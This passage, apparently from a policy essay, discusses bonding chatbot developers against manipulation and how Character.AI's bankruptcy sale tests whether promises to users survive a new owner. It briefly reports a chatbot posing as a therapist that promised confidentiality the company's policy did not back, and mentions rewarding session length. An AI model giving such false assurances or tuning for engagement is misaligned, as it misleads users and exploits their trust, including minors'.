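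American mining companies post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land, but no major chatbot developer appears to have posted one against manipulation. A developer would have to forfeit the bond for a breach that an auditor can establish, such as using session length, or a prediction of it, in a reward signal. Refusing an audit would also have to count as a breach. Schelling's warning about bets applies here too, so the trustee should have no power to release the money early and no share in it if the company breaches the commitment.

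### When the company is sold

Character.AI's bankruptcy is testing whether promises to users survive a change of owner. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its platform up for sale. The disputed promises concern privacy, not manipulation. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

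Character.AI's chatbots promised more privacy than the company's written policy did. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between them. The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the written policy "ambiguous", according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). A user who relied on the chatbot's promise might therefore have no clear written promise to enforce.

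State attorneys general tried to attach nine user data conditions to the sale of Character.AI, but the draft contract left out all of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Under the version signed on 16 November, Character.AI's privacy assurances would lapse when the sale closed. The contract also required a court order moving users' chats without further consent, and it put no privacy or safety duties on the buyer after closing (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

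Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The court appointed a monitor to review the sale of personal data, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026).

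The pressure seems to have had some effect. Announcing the auction result on 2 December, Character.AI said that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the winning bid as more than $32 million and describes the buyer as committed to high safety and privacy standards. That commitment is another promise, and the company making it was formed less than three weeks earlier. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December and could still impose conditions.

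A promise not to tune a chatbot for engagement would have had less protection than a privacy promise. US bankruptcy law has a special procedure for selling personal information against a company's stated policy, but it has none for promises about training. The new owner could retrain the models it had bought, and users who wanted compensation from the old one would have to claim alongside its other creditors. The buyer would also have a reason to drop the promise, since the Justice Department said in its filing that people used the platform for an average of two hours a day. To bind a new owner, the promise would have to be in the sale order or in a contract the buyer had agreed to take over. A bond held by an independent trustee could also survive the sale, if its terms covered whoever ran the model next.
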